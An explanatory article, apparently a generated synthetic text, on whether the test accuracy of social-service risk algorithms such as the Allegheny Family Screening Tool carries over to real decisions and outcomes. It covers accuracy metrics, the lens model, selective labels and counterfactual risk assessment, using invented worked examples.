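# Ecological validity of algorithms in social services: when a model's test performance carries over to practice

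## Decision-support algorithms and the services that use them

A decision-support algorithm is a computer program that gives staff a score, a ranking, a flag or a draft text to inform a decision they still make themselves. Agencies for child protection, homelessness, employment and welfare benefits use such programs because they have more people to assess than they have time or services for. Developers build most of these programs by looking through thousands of past cases with known outcomes for patterns associated with bad outcomes, then applying those patterns to new cases. They usually test the program on other past cases that they didn't use to build it.

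A good test result means that the program sorted old cases well. It doesn't show whether staff then make better decisions or whether clients end up better off. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that some systems fail to improve people's lives even though their models predict accurately. Child protection is the fullest example to start with, because one American county has published an unusually detailed account of how its tool works.

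### From a hotline call to an outcome

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive and investigate reports of possible abuse and neglect, provide services to families who need help keeping children safe, and find relatives or foster families for children who cannot stay at home (Child Welfare Information Gateway, *How the Child Welfare System Works*, 2025). Most reports do not lead to placement outside the home. Staff "screen in" a report if they decide it warrants a response, normally an investigation. They may "screen out" a report if it contains too little information to follow up or does not meet the state's legal definition of maltreatment (Child Welfare Information Gateway, 2025).

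Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the yearly federal statistics, reports that agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017. Changes in policy and practice probably explain much of the drop. Some of the screened-in referrals went to "alternative response", a lighter track in which a worker assesses the family and offers services without ruling on whether maltreatment occurred. Agencies found 532,228 children to be victims, and 296,738 of them received services of some kind.

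In an invented example, a teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, calls the hotline about an eight-year-old boy who comes to school hungry. The teacher believes his mother drinks heavily. The boy has a five-year-old sister. The call screener writes down the allegation, checks the names against county records and adds anyone else who lives in the home.

State law then divides reports into two classes. Abuse and severe neglect fall under "child protective services", and the county must start an investigation within 24 hours. These made up 17% of reports in 2015, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The teacher's worry falls under "general protective services", where the screener and a supervisor can close the report, send a worker to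 see the family before deciding (a "field screen"), or open a formal investigation. The algorithm's score informs only this decision.

If they screen the report in, an investigator finds out what has happened and whether the children are in danger of further harm. The agency may then close the matter, or open a case and offer help such as counselling or supervision. If the danger is serious enough, it can ask a judge to remove the children. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), from August 2016 to November 2018 the county accepted for services about 39% of the general protective referrals it investigated, and in about 9% at least one child left home within 90 days. The county's records capture only part of how the boy and his sister fare afterwards, which is the outcome that matters.

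Other places organise the same choice differently. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large western county where a facilitator and up to three caseworkers screen most reports together, in sessions each morning and afternoon.

Similar decisions come up across social services. Homelessness agencies have to rank people for housing and other help because there is not enough for everyone who asks. Job centres choose which jobseekers to send to training and other programmes, and Austria developed a profiling tool that could guide this choice. Benefits agencies choose which claims to check for fraud. Liu and colleagues list all of these among the uses of data-derived predictions.

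### Checklists, predictive models and language models

The most common aid in American child protection is a points-based checklist called Structured Decision Making (SDM). A caseworker answers a fixed set of questions about the family, each answer adds or deducts points, and the total determines the risk level. About two thirds of states use some version of it, according to a research summary published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in April 2024. The form has to be short enough for a busy worker to complete, some items require subjective judgement, and workers make mistakes filling it in. Haim and Vaithianathan add that many states and counties use the same SDM weights, typically without checking that they suit the local population.

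A predictive risk model instead uses records that the agency already holds. Statistical software estimates the weights from past cases, and the model can use hundreds of items that no worker would have time to enter by hand. However, the score mostly leaves out the caller's account. The model can include the type of allegation, if the agency codes it, but not the teacher's description of the boy.

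On past records, the models have done better than the alternatives. In a California comparison reported in the county's research summary, 74.9% of the children whom a predictive model ranked in the top 7% for risk later entered foster care, against 50.3% of an equally large group ranked highest by SDM. Allegheny's developers also tried a simple rule that marks a report as high risk if anyone on it has had at least two referrals in the previous year. The rule picked out 21% of referrals, and 15% of the children in them entered foster care within two years, compared with 27% for the 21% of referrals that the model ranked highest. People who had helped build the Allegheny tool carried out both comparisons, and both sorted old cases with no caseworker involved.

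Language models can produce a summary, a draft letter or a suggested category from a case note or interview transcript. Their developers train them mainly on general writing, so an agency that adopts one may have no single recorded event, such as entry to foster care, to check the output against. Liu and colleagues still apply the same framework to them as to older models wherever an institution uses the output to make decisions about people.

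### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County has used its predictive risk model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), since August 2016. It was the first tool of its kind in child welfare, according to the county Department of Human Services' current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A team under Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it. Until then the county had no formal assessment tool. Screeners could look up a family's history in a large shared database, but they had little time to do so and no consistent way of weighing what they found. When the developers scored old referrals, they found that staff had investigated 48% of the cases the model rated lowest risk and closed a quarter of those it rated highest risk without an investigation. These ratings are the model's own estimates, but later outcomes gave them some support, since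 only 1% of the low-risk investigations led to foster care within two years.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the tool, which replaced the first at the end of 2018. The tool draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. It computes a history for the child and for the other people on the report, including parents, siblings and the alleged perpetrator. This history includes, for instance, the number of referrals in the past 90 or 365 days and the number of months in the county jail. The developers started with 451 candidate variables and kept 126, using a form of regression that discards predictors of little use. Race is not an input, although some of the inputs correlate with it.

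Each child on the report receives a score from 1 to 20. Each step covers 5% of the child-referrals in the development data, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5% for predicted risk. The score is a rank and should not be read as a percentage. Staff see only the highest score in the household. If one child scores 11 and a sibling scores 14, they see 14.

**What it predicts.** The first version predicted removal from home within two years for children the county investigated, and a new referral within two years for those it screened out. The developers dropped the referral prediction, partly because a family in a custody dispute can attract repeated calls without any serious abuse. Later versions predict only removal by court order within two years. The county's public page loosely describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Removal is a proxy outcome, a recorded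 event that stands in for the harm the agency wants to prevent.

Only the call screener and the supervisor see the score, so it cannot directly influence the findings of investigators and caseworkers. Under the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the home triggers a "high-risk protocol". The screen then shows that label instead of the number and sets the decision to "screen in" by default. If every child is at least seven, a score of 1 to 12 triggers a "low-risk protocol", which sets the default to "screen out". Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The teacher's report scored 14, which falls under neither protocol, so the screener sees the number and gets no recommendation. Some reports get no score because the database holds too little about the family. In April 2017, roughly one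 report in ten had no score for this reason.

### Measuring accuracy: an invented agency

Developers first choose a label, the recorded outcome they train the model to predict and test it against. For the current AFST, the label is removal within two years.

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 reports a year and investigates 4,000 of them. A child later suffers harm in 800 of the 10,000 cases, and the agency learns of all 800, which no real agency does. Its model flags 1,000 reports as high risk, including 300 of the 800 in which a child is later harmed.

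| | Child later suffers harm | No later harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 8,500 | 9,000 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases in which harm follows, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of harm cases that the model flags, here 300 out of 800, or 37.5%. Flagging 1,000 cases at random would catch about 80 of the 800, so the model does nearly four times better than chance. It also flags 700 families in which no harm follows and misses 500 in which it does. The percentage of correct answers is a poor guide when the event is rare, because a program that never flagged anyone would get 92% of these cases right, while this model gets 88%.

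The threshold is the score at which the model starts flagging reports. Suppose the agency lowers it until the model flags 2,000 reports, and the extra 1,000 include another 140 harm cases. Recall rises to 55% and precision falls to 22%. No statistic can determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on how many families the agency can investigate and how it weighs a missed child against a needless investigation.

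AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen one of the 800 harm cases has a higher score than a randomly chosen one of the other 9,200, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the invented agency threw away the scores and kept only the flags, only the harm case would be flagged in 0.375 × 0.924 = 34.7% of pairs, and only the other case in 0.625 × 0.076 = 4.8%. The remaining 60.6% would be ties, so the AUC would be 0.347 + 0.303, or 0.65. Finer scores could raise it by ranking the harm case higher in more than half of the tied pairs.

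The AUC averages over every possible pair of cases, so it includes many cases far from the point of decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore treat performance at the county's high- and low-risk cut-offs as the more important metric.

Calibration concerns the size of the predicted chances rather than their order. Harm follows in 300 of the 1,000 flagged cases, so the model is well calibrated for that group if it gives them an average chance of 30%. If every predicted chance were doubled, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a worker who took the 60% at face value would expect twice the actual danger. The AFST's scores are ranks, which need to be converted into chances before they can be read this way. In the test data for the second version, about 55% of child-referrals with a score of 20 led to removal within two years.

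That version had an AUC of 0.76. Its high-risk flag, under the rules at the time, covered 23.8% of referrals, with a precision of 47.6% and a recall of 53.7%. Slightly more than half of the flagged referrals did not end in a removal, and nearly half of the referrals that ended in a removal were not flagged. A test figure can also be wrong because of a mistake in the test itself. The developers first reported an AUC of about 0.77 for the original AFST, then found that they had put some siblings in the data used to build the model and others in the test data, so the model was tested partly on families it had been built on. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services now gives the figure as 0.70.

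### From record to outcome

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should study a prediction together with the decision it informs and the outcome that follows. Adding the data behind the prediction and the help a family receives after the decision makes a chain of five links: record, score, decision, service, outcome. In the teacher's case, the record is whatever the county's databases hold about the household, and the score is the 14 on the screen. The decision is the supervisor's choice to investigate or not, the service is the help the family gets, if any, and the outcome is how the two children fare.

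Precision, recall and AUC compare the score with a recorded outcome, without measuring the decision and the service that come between them. The invented agency, for example, already investigates 4,000 reports a year, four times as many as the model flags. If its staff would have investigated 290 of the 300 correctly flagged cases anyway, the flag can bring at most ten more harmed children to an investigator's attention. Those ten benefit only if the investigation leads to a service that has room for them and works.

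## What ecological validity means for an algorithm

Researchers often use "ecological validity" to describe whether a test result will hold under ordinary working conditions. The term comes from psychology, where it first had a narrower meaning. Both meanings are useful for thinking about risk scores.

### Brunswik's cues and the "real world"

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s. He studied how people and animals use cues to infer what they can't observe directly, and he defined a cue's ecological validity as its correlation with the thing it indicates. *Psychology's Scientific Revolution* (Hammond, 1978) gives the example of judging people's intelligence from the height of their foreheads or from their vocabulary. Whichever cue correlates more strongly with intelligence has the higher ecological validity. A risk score is also a cue in this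 sense. For the screener who takes the teacher's call in Allegheny County, the score of 14 on the screen and the boy's hunger are both cues to future harm.

Brunswik separately argued for "representative design", in which a study samples situations as carefully as it samples people. Psychologists usually tested many subjects on only one or two arbitrary examples, which Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, calls a "double standard". In one experiment from 1977, which Hammond cites in the earlier paper, 118 people rated a single person. The finding might hold for other raters, but the experiment gives no grounds for extending it to other people being rated. Tests of algorithms can have the same gap. A developer may test a model on tens of thousands of referrals that cover many families but come from only one agency with one set of rules.

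By Hammond's account, psychologists such as Urie Bronfenbrenner and Ulric Neisser began using "ecological validity" from 1974 onwards to mean that an experiment resembles everyday life, or that its results hold outside the laboratory. Hammond objected that this confused the validity of a cue with representative design, and that people who appeal to the "real world" never define it. Without a list of the conditions that matter, nobody can check whether an experiment reproduces them.

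Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) renewed the complaint in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*. They found that psychologists apply "ecological validity" to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, seldom with a definition. Many use it to describe how natural or complex an experiment is, but these qualities depend on who is judging. At the end of the nineteenth century, the psychologist Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in boxes as unnatural, and Thorndike replied that Mills had not said what specifically was wrong with the boxes. Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the context they are interested in instead of appealing to the real world. Researchers who study where people look during conversation, for instance, could describe how people look at each other while baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room.

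Not everyone fully accepts this criticism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says it is not a fault in itself for a term's meaning to change as ideas develop. It agrees, though, that researchers often use "ecological validity" superficially to praise their own work or attack other people's. Banaji and Crowder (1989) warned that an obsession with realistic methods could get in the way of real discoveries.

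The advice to specify the context suits algorithms well, because an agency's working conditions are fairly easy to list. For a decision-support algorithm, ecological validity is the degree to which its test results hold under the conditions in which an agency uses it. In Allegheny, those conditions include which reports receive a score, who sees it, what the default decision is, and which services a family can get afterwards. A claim that the county's tool "works in the real world" would not specify any of these conditions.

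### The lens model

Brunswik pictured cues as a lens between a person and the world. Later researchers turned this picture into an equation that separates the reasons why a judgement may be inaccurate. As *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) sets out, they fit two regressions to the same set of cues. One finds the weights that best predict the actual outcome, and the other finds the weights that best reproduce the judge's own judgements. The lens model equation combines the results:

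r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, define the terms as follows:

- r is achievement, the correlation between the judgements and the outcome.
- Re is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It is low for a judge who gives different answers on similar facts.
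- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judgements that the two regressions fail to explain.

The equation follows from how regression works. Each regression splits its target into a part that depends on the cues and a remainder uncorrelated with them. The judgements can therefore correlate with the outcome only through a correlation between the two cue-based parts or between the two remainders. If the outcome and the judgements both have a standard deviation of 1, the cue-based parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders have standard deviations equal to the two square roots in the equation. Multiplying each correlation by the matching standard deviations gives the equation's two terms.

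Suppose a caseworker rates the risk in a series of reports, and Re is 0.45, Rs is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0. Achievement is then 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.8, or about 0.32. The worker weighs the evidence almost correctly (G) and is fairly consistent (Rs), but the ratings are still only loosely related to what happens. Perfect consistency would raise achievement to about 0.41, and perfect weights as well would raise it to 0.45, the maximum while C is 0.

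A formula is perfectly consistent because it always gives the same answer to the same inputs. Kaufmann and colleagues report that earlier reviews generally found that replacing judges with a linear model of their own judgements slightly improved accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues' own review, which corrected for flaws such as measurement error, found a larger improvement.

The last term, C, accounts for anything a worker knows that the formula misses. It averaged 0.08 in the earlier research that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, which would raise this worker's achievement from 0.32 to about 0.37. It could matter more in child protection, because a screener who interprets the teacher's description of the boy well can detect danger that no weighting of the county's records would reveal.

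In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed, five social workers read the admission data of 40 psychiatric patients and judged who would become violent within a week. Their achievement, the correlation between their judgments and what happened, was 0.18. The study was tiny, but the 30 psychologists and psychiatrists in a similar study did no better, at 0.12.

The test conditions can also change the result. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' judgements of written cases with their judgements of physically simulated patients. The nurses were just as consistent with the simulated patients but less accurate, and their use of vital signs and symptoms matched the outcome less well (G was lower). A trial of a risk score on written cases could likewise overstate how well caseworkers will judge during live calls.

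### How predictable are people's lives?

In the Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017, researchers predicted teenagers' school grades with an Re of about 0.45. Hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes at age 15, including grades, eviction and material hardship, for children born in large American cities around 2000. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contestants had 12,942 items of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and 2,121 cases with known grades to learn from. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts 160 submitted models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, and describes all of them as poor predictors.

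The organisers scored the models by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best R² for grades was 0.19, and its square root, about 0.44, corresponds roughly to Re. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict, and the best models did only modestly better than a regression with four variables picked by an expert.

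*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data Challenge to Predict Fertility* (2024) lists several explanations that researchers have offered for poor predictions: their understanding of child development may be incomplete, the sample may have been too small for machine learning, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable. Lundberg and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. "Irreducible error" is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. "Learning error" is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for such a group. More cases or a better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. Recording more about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but the model then has more to learn from the same number of cases.

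To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 and reported 1.75. He attended school online and that term had been working in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him come back upstairs. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when her mother's life was unstable. The survey had no question about such help. At age nine, Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the answer did not distinguish her from children whose relationships were merely cool. An agency's records would probably not include most of this either.

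More recent work suggests that poor prediction extends beyond the six outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, equivalent to an Re of about 0.17. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income, with an R² of 0.53. Complex models added little. Their median gain over a single-variable regression was 0.01, and only 0.06 for the most predictable tenth of outcomes.

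These figures are not a fixed limit on how well models can predict in social services. Cantrell and colleagues note that agencies often predict weeks or months ahead, whereas the survey models predicted six years ahead. Agencies also tend to have records on more people but less detail about each, and more records may not make up for missing detail. They cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than data from a large population register, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. The survey models' task was easier in one respect, because researchers built and tested them on children of the same generation, while an agency has to apply its model to later cases.

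New kinds of data may make some outcomes more predictable. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports successful predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. This result does not show whether case notes hold comparable information about future harm.

A score with a low R² can still be useful for ranking people. In the invented agency described earlier, the high-risk flag has a correlation of 0.27 with later harm, or an R² of about 0.07, yet harm follows in 30% of flagged cases and 5.6% of the others. R² is also hard to compare between events of different frequency. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* raises this problem about the Challenge, where 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction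 and 21% a layoff. But when outcomes are hard to predict, even a good model will misjudge many individual families.

### Construct, external and ecological validity

An accurate model is of little use if it predicts the wrong thing. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, argue that an algorithm needs at least three qualities before its use in high-stakes decisions is justified. Validity means the algorithm measures or predicts what its designers intend. Value-alignment means its goals and behaviour fit the values of the people it affects, such as fairness and privacy. Reliability means its output stays consistent across users, occasions and conditions. Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for judging fairness. For example, if police arrest some groups more readily than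 others for the same conduct, a model that predicts re-arrest may look accurate and fair when tested on arrests but be neither when judged on actual crime.

Within validity they borrow several distinctions from the social sciences. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept, and researchers can examine it in several ways:

- **Face validity:** the measure looks reasonable. Removal from home plausibly has something to do with harm. This is a weak test, which can rule out a bad measure but cannot establish a good one.
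- **Convergent validity:** the measure agrees with another measure of the same concept taken at the same time. The agreement means less if both have the same flaw, as they might if both came from the child protection agency's own decisions.
- **Discriminant validity:** the measure does not track things it should be unrelated to. A supposed measure of danger to children would fail if it mainly tracked how often a family had used public services.
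- **Predictive validity:** the measure predicts a related event later on. Coston and colleagues cite evidence that Allegheny's removal score also picked out children at higher risk of hospital treatment for an injury.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study's claims hold in the setting studied. Coston and colleagues define external validity as the degree to which those claims hold in real-world contexts with different people, cultures, technology or times. Holleman and colleagues observe that many psychologists use "ecological validity" for much the same thing, but the distinction is useful for algorithms. Whether the Allegheny tool would rank families equally well in Ohio is a question of external validity. Its ecological validity can fail within Allegheny itself, for example if the score still ranks families correctly but supervisors ignore it. Construct validity is separate from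 both, since a model could predict removals accurately in every county and still predict harm poorly.

### Moving a tool and putting it to use

Selbst and colleagues, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), describe a "portability trap". Computer scientists value reusable code, but a tool built for one social setting may be inaccurate or harmful in another. Many social agencies take this risk because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they lack the data or staff to train their own model. They buy one from a vendor or adopt a publicly available one instead. The accuracy figures that come with it usually describe a different population or task.

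The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital model for detecting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), is a well-documented case of test performance that did not carry over to practice. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model had a reported AUC of over 0.80. When outside researchers checked it on thousands of hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis. It also raised alerts for 18% of all patients, enough for staff to start ignoring them, according to Liu and colleagues. Checking a model on local records before use can catch this kind of failure, but it cannot show whether local staff will act on the score or whether local services are any good.

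For this reason Liu and colleagues argue that deploying a model is a policy intervention. The agency also introduces rules about which cases get a score, who sees it and what they may do in response. Two counties could install the same model but adopt quite different policies by setting different rules. The effect of a policy also depends on what it replaces. Allegheny's hurried screeners might have benefited from a tool that only summarised the county's database, while a county with a careful review process already in place would have less to gain.

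This view also makes it harder to credit a model with later improvements. Courts in some American states adopted risk scores for defendants awaiting trial while prosecutors were also changing their practices, and Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much the scores contributed to any fall in jail populations.

A prediction alone is sometimes enough to make a decision. Raji and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry, so a good rain forecast is all the decision requires. In child protection, both the forecast and the remedy are uncertain, and an accurate warning is little use if nobody knows which service would help the family.

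### Transfer at three levels

Transfer, when a test result carries over to practice, can succeed or fail at three levels. It succeeds for predictions if the score is as accurate on the cases staff now receive as it was on the test cases. It succeeds for decisions if staff choose better with the tool than they would have without it, and for outcomes if clients end up better off than they would have been without it.

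Accuracy tests cover only an algorithm's predictions. Laboratory experiments can show how people respond to a score, and comparing real decisions made with and without the score can show whether it changes what an agency does. Researchers have to track clients in both conditions to learn about outcomes. Raji and colleagues observe that separate research communities carry out these studies, so the evidence on a single tool is often scattered.

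A tool can have benefits that its accuracy test didn't measure. A score with mediocre accuracy might still help if it led screeners to open family files they would otherwise have skipped.

At the invented agency, correct predictions prevent little harm. The model flags 300 of the 800 children who later suffer harm. Suppose, a little more generously than before, that staff would have investigated 250 of those 300 without the flag. Of the other 50, staff act on the flag for 30. The agency offers a service to 15 of these, 10 families accept it, and it prevents harm to two children.

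| Stage | Children remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model and later harmed | 300 | |
| Staff would not have investigated without the flag | 50 | 17% |
| Staff act on the flag | 30 | 60% |
| Agency offers a service | 15 | 50% |
| Family accepts | 10 | 67% |
| Service prevents the harm | 2 | 20% |

The model's recall is 37.5% throughout, but the tool prevents 0.25% of the harm. Better predictions would help only slightly. If the model flagged 330 of the harmed children and the later shares stayed the same, the tool would prevent 2.2 harms. If the agency instead offered the service to all 30 families whose flags it acted on, and the last two shares stayed the same, the tool would prevent four.

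Preventing two harms could still be worth the cost of the software, but this calculation is too simple to settle that. It assumes that the agency learns of every harm, when real agencies see some outcomes only for the families they investigate. It counts no benefit from the flag for the 250 children whose families staff would have investigated anyway, although a high score might have led to an earlier visit. It also leaves out the effects on the 700 flagged cases in which no harm follows. Some of those families will go through an investigation they would otherwise have avoided, and others may receive help they value.

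The largest omission is the effect on everyone else. Staff can't tell in advance which flagged children will suffer harm, so to reach those 30 they also have to investigate flagged families where no harm would have occurred. If the agency can carry out only 4,000 investigations a year, each extra one displaces another. The model fails to flag 500 of the children who later suffer harm, and some of the displaced investigations may have been into their families. If those investigations would have prevented two harms, the tool has no net benefit, and if they would have prevented more, it has made things worse. A score can also help by giving supervisors the confidence to close low-risk reports and spend the time on harder ones.

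## Outcomes that the service system itself produces

An agency learns only of the harms that reach its records. If the screener closes the teacher's report about the hungry boy, Allegheny County will write down nothing more about him unless someone calls again. If the county investigates, its records may show that an investigator confirmed the allegation, that the mother accepted treatment, or that a judge removed the children. Each entry depends partly on how the children are doing and partly on what the adults around them decided.

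Developers who take labels from an agency's records face three problems. The label reflects the agency's decisions as well as the family's need. It is missing for people the agency turned away. It also reflects the effect of any help the agency gave.

### Re-referral, substantiation and removal

A re-referral is a new call to the hotline about a child who has been reported before. In their paper on validity, Coston and colleagues describe it as a noisy proxy for harm. People report some families in which nothing is wrong and fail to report some children who are suffering. At the same level of risk, a new report is also more likely if the family is poor or not white.

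The first version of Allegheny's tool scored each child's risk of removal and of re-referral, and showed the screener the higher score. Custody disputes were one of several reasons for dropping the re-referral model. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that Black children are more over-represented among referrals than at any later step, so a model that predicts referrals over-represents them too. Screeners also felt that many families with high re-referral scores did not need investigating. When the developers compared both scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral score added no information beyond the removal score.

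Substantiation is an investigator's finding that maltreatment took place. It depends on both what happened and the evidence the investigator can gather. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a study that tried to predict abuse from health insurance claims, cites earlier research showing that unsubstantiated reports strongly predict later substantiated investigations, fatal injuries and emergency visits. A model trained on substantiation would count many of the children in these reports as safe.

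Removal is a more serious event, and in Allegheny the label requires a court order, but it still depends heavily on staff judgement. According to research cited in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, a worker's opinion of the risk can account for most of the variation in removals, even where staff use a scoring tool.

Any single label also covers only part of what screeners want to prevent, which includes both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A model that predicts one of these well may do worse when judged on both.

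### Families whose outcomes nobody records

The county can remove a child only after an investigation, so a screened-out report has no removal outcome unless a later report leads to an investigation. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed.

Vaithianathan and colleagues had records of 82,211 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014, but built and tested the second version of the AFST on the 45,801 that staff had screened in. The AUC of 0.76 therefore measures performance on reports that someone had already judged worth investigating. In practice, the tool also scores the kinds of report that staff used to screen out.

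At the invented agency, staff investigated the families of 500 of the 800 children who later suffer harm and screened out the other 300. The model flags 250 of the 500 and 50 of the 300. Suppose also that 600 of its 1,000 flags are on reports that staff investigated.

| | Investigated | Screened out | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Child later suffers harm | 500 | 300 | 800 |
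| Flagged | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, and child later suffers harm | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Recall | 50% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Precision | 41.7% | 12.5% | 30% |

If the agency learns about harm only through its investigations, it can calculate recall and precision only for the investigated reports in the first column. It would report a recall of 50% and a precision of 42%, when the true figures are 37.5% and 30%. The AUC of the flags alone would be 0.70 on the investigated reports and 0.65 on all reports.

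Treating the screened-out children as unharmed would not solve the problem. Precision would appear to be 25%, and recall would still appear to be 50% because the 300 missing cases would not be counted as harmed. Developers who trained a new model on these labels would also be training it on 300 harmed children marked as safe.

The model might do better on investigated families than on the rest because staff tend to investigate people with a long history, whose records are fuller. It might instead do worse on investigated families if staff found most of the 500 through what callers told them and the records held little about those families. An agency can't tell which applies from the investigated cases alone.

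Researchers can estimate the missing figures from the records of screened-out families, which the agency still holds, if they assume that these records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If that assumption is implausible, Coston and colleagues suggest looking for a factor that affects who gets investigated but has no other effect on the outcome. One such factor might be which screener happens to answer the phone, if some are stricter than others.

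### When past help makes a family look safe

Suppose 100 families look alike in an agency's records, and 40 of them would be reported again within six months if nobody investigated. Staff investigate 80 of the families, and the resulting services cut their risk from 40% to 10%. The records then show that eight of these 80 families and eight of the other 20 were reported again, or 16% overall. In a second group of 100 families, the risk is 20% and staff investigate none of them, so the records show 20%.

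A model trained on these records ranks the second group as riskier, although the first group's risk is twice as high without help. If staff follow the model and close reports on the first group, they withdraw help from the families who benefited from it.

The 16% prediction is correct as long as the agency keeps investigating the same families and offering the same services. Liu and colleagues call this kind of model brittle because it fails when a service closes or expands, or when a county with different services adopts it. Such a model can also overestimate risk. In criminal justice, Koepke and Robinson use the term "zombie predictions" for scores that don't account for recent reforms and so predict more reoffending than now occurs.

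### Counterfactual risk assessment

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose predicting what would happen if the agency did not investigate. They use the following notation:

- X is the information available about a report.
- T is the decision, 1 for screening in and 0 for screening out.
- Y is the recorded outcome, 1 if the bad event occurs and 0 if not.
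- Y(0) is the outcome the family would have if the agency screened the report out, and Y(1) the outcome if it screened the report in.

An ordinary risk model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among reports with the same information. A counterfactual model estimates E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if the agency had screened all of those reports out. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a family that staff investigated, so the method needs three assumptions:

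- **Consistency:** Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0). The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision staff made, and investigating one family does not change another family's outcome.
- **Exchangeability:** Y(0) is independent of T given X. Among reports with the same information, the ones staff screened in would have done no better or worse without an investigation than the ones they screened out.
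- **Positivity:** every report had some chance of being screened out. If π(X) is the probability of screening in, π(X) must be below 1.

Exchangeability implies that E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0]. By consistency, this equals E[Y | X, T = 0], which contains only variables the agency can observe. Developers can therefore train the model on screened-out reports alone. In the example, eight of the 20 uninvestigated families in the first group were re-referred, which gives the correct risk of 40%.

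No test can confirm exchangeability. Coston and colleagues consider it a reasonable assumption in Allegheny because their data contained most of what screeners use, including the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. But a screener may hear something alarming in a teacher's voice that no rating captures. Investigated families would then be in more danger than screened-out families with similar records, and the model would underestimate the investigated families' risk.

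The model also needs a fair test. Testing it only on screened-out reports would bring back the problem of selective labels, with the two groups reversed. Coston and colleagues instead estimate the average of Y(0) over all n reports with a "doubly robust" formula:

(1/n) × Σ { ŝ₀(Xᵢ) + [(1 − Tᵢ) / (1 − π̂(Xᵢ))] × [Yᵢ − ŝ₀(Xᵢ)] }

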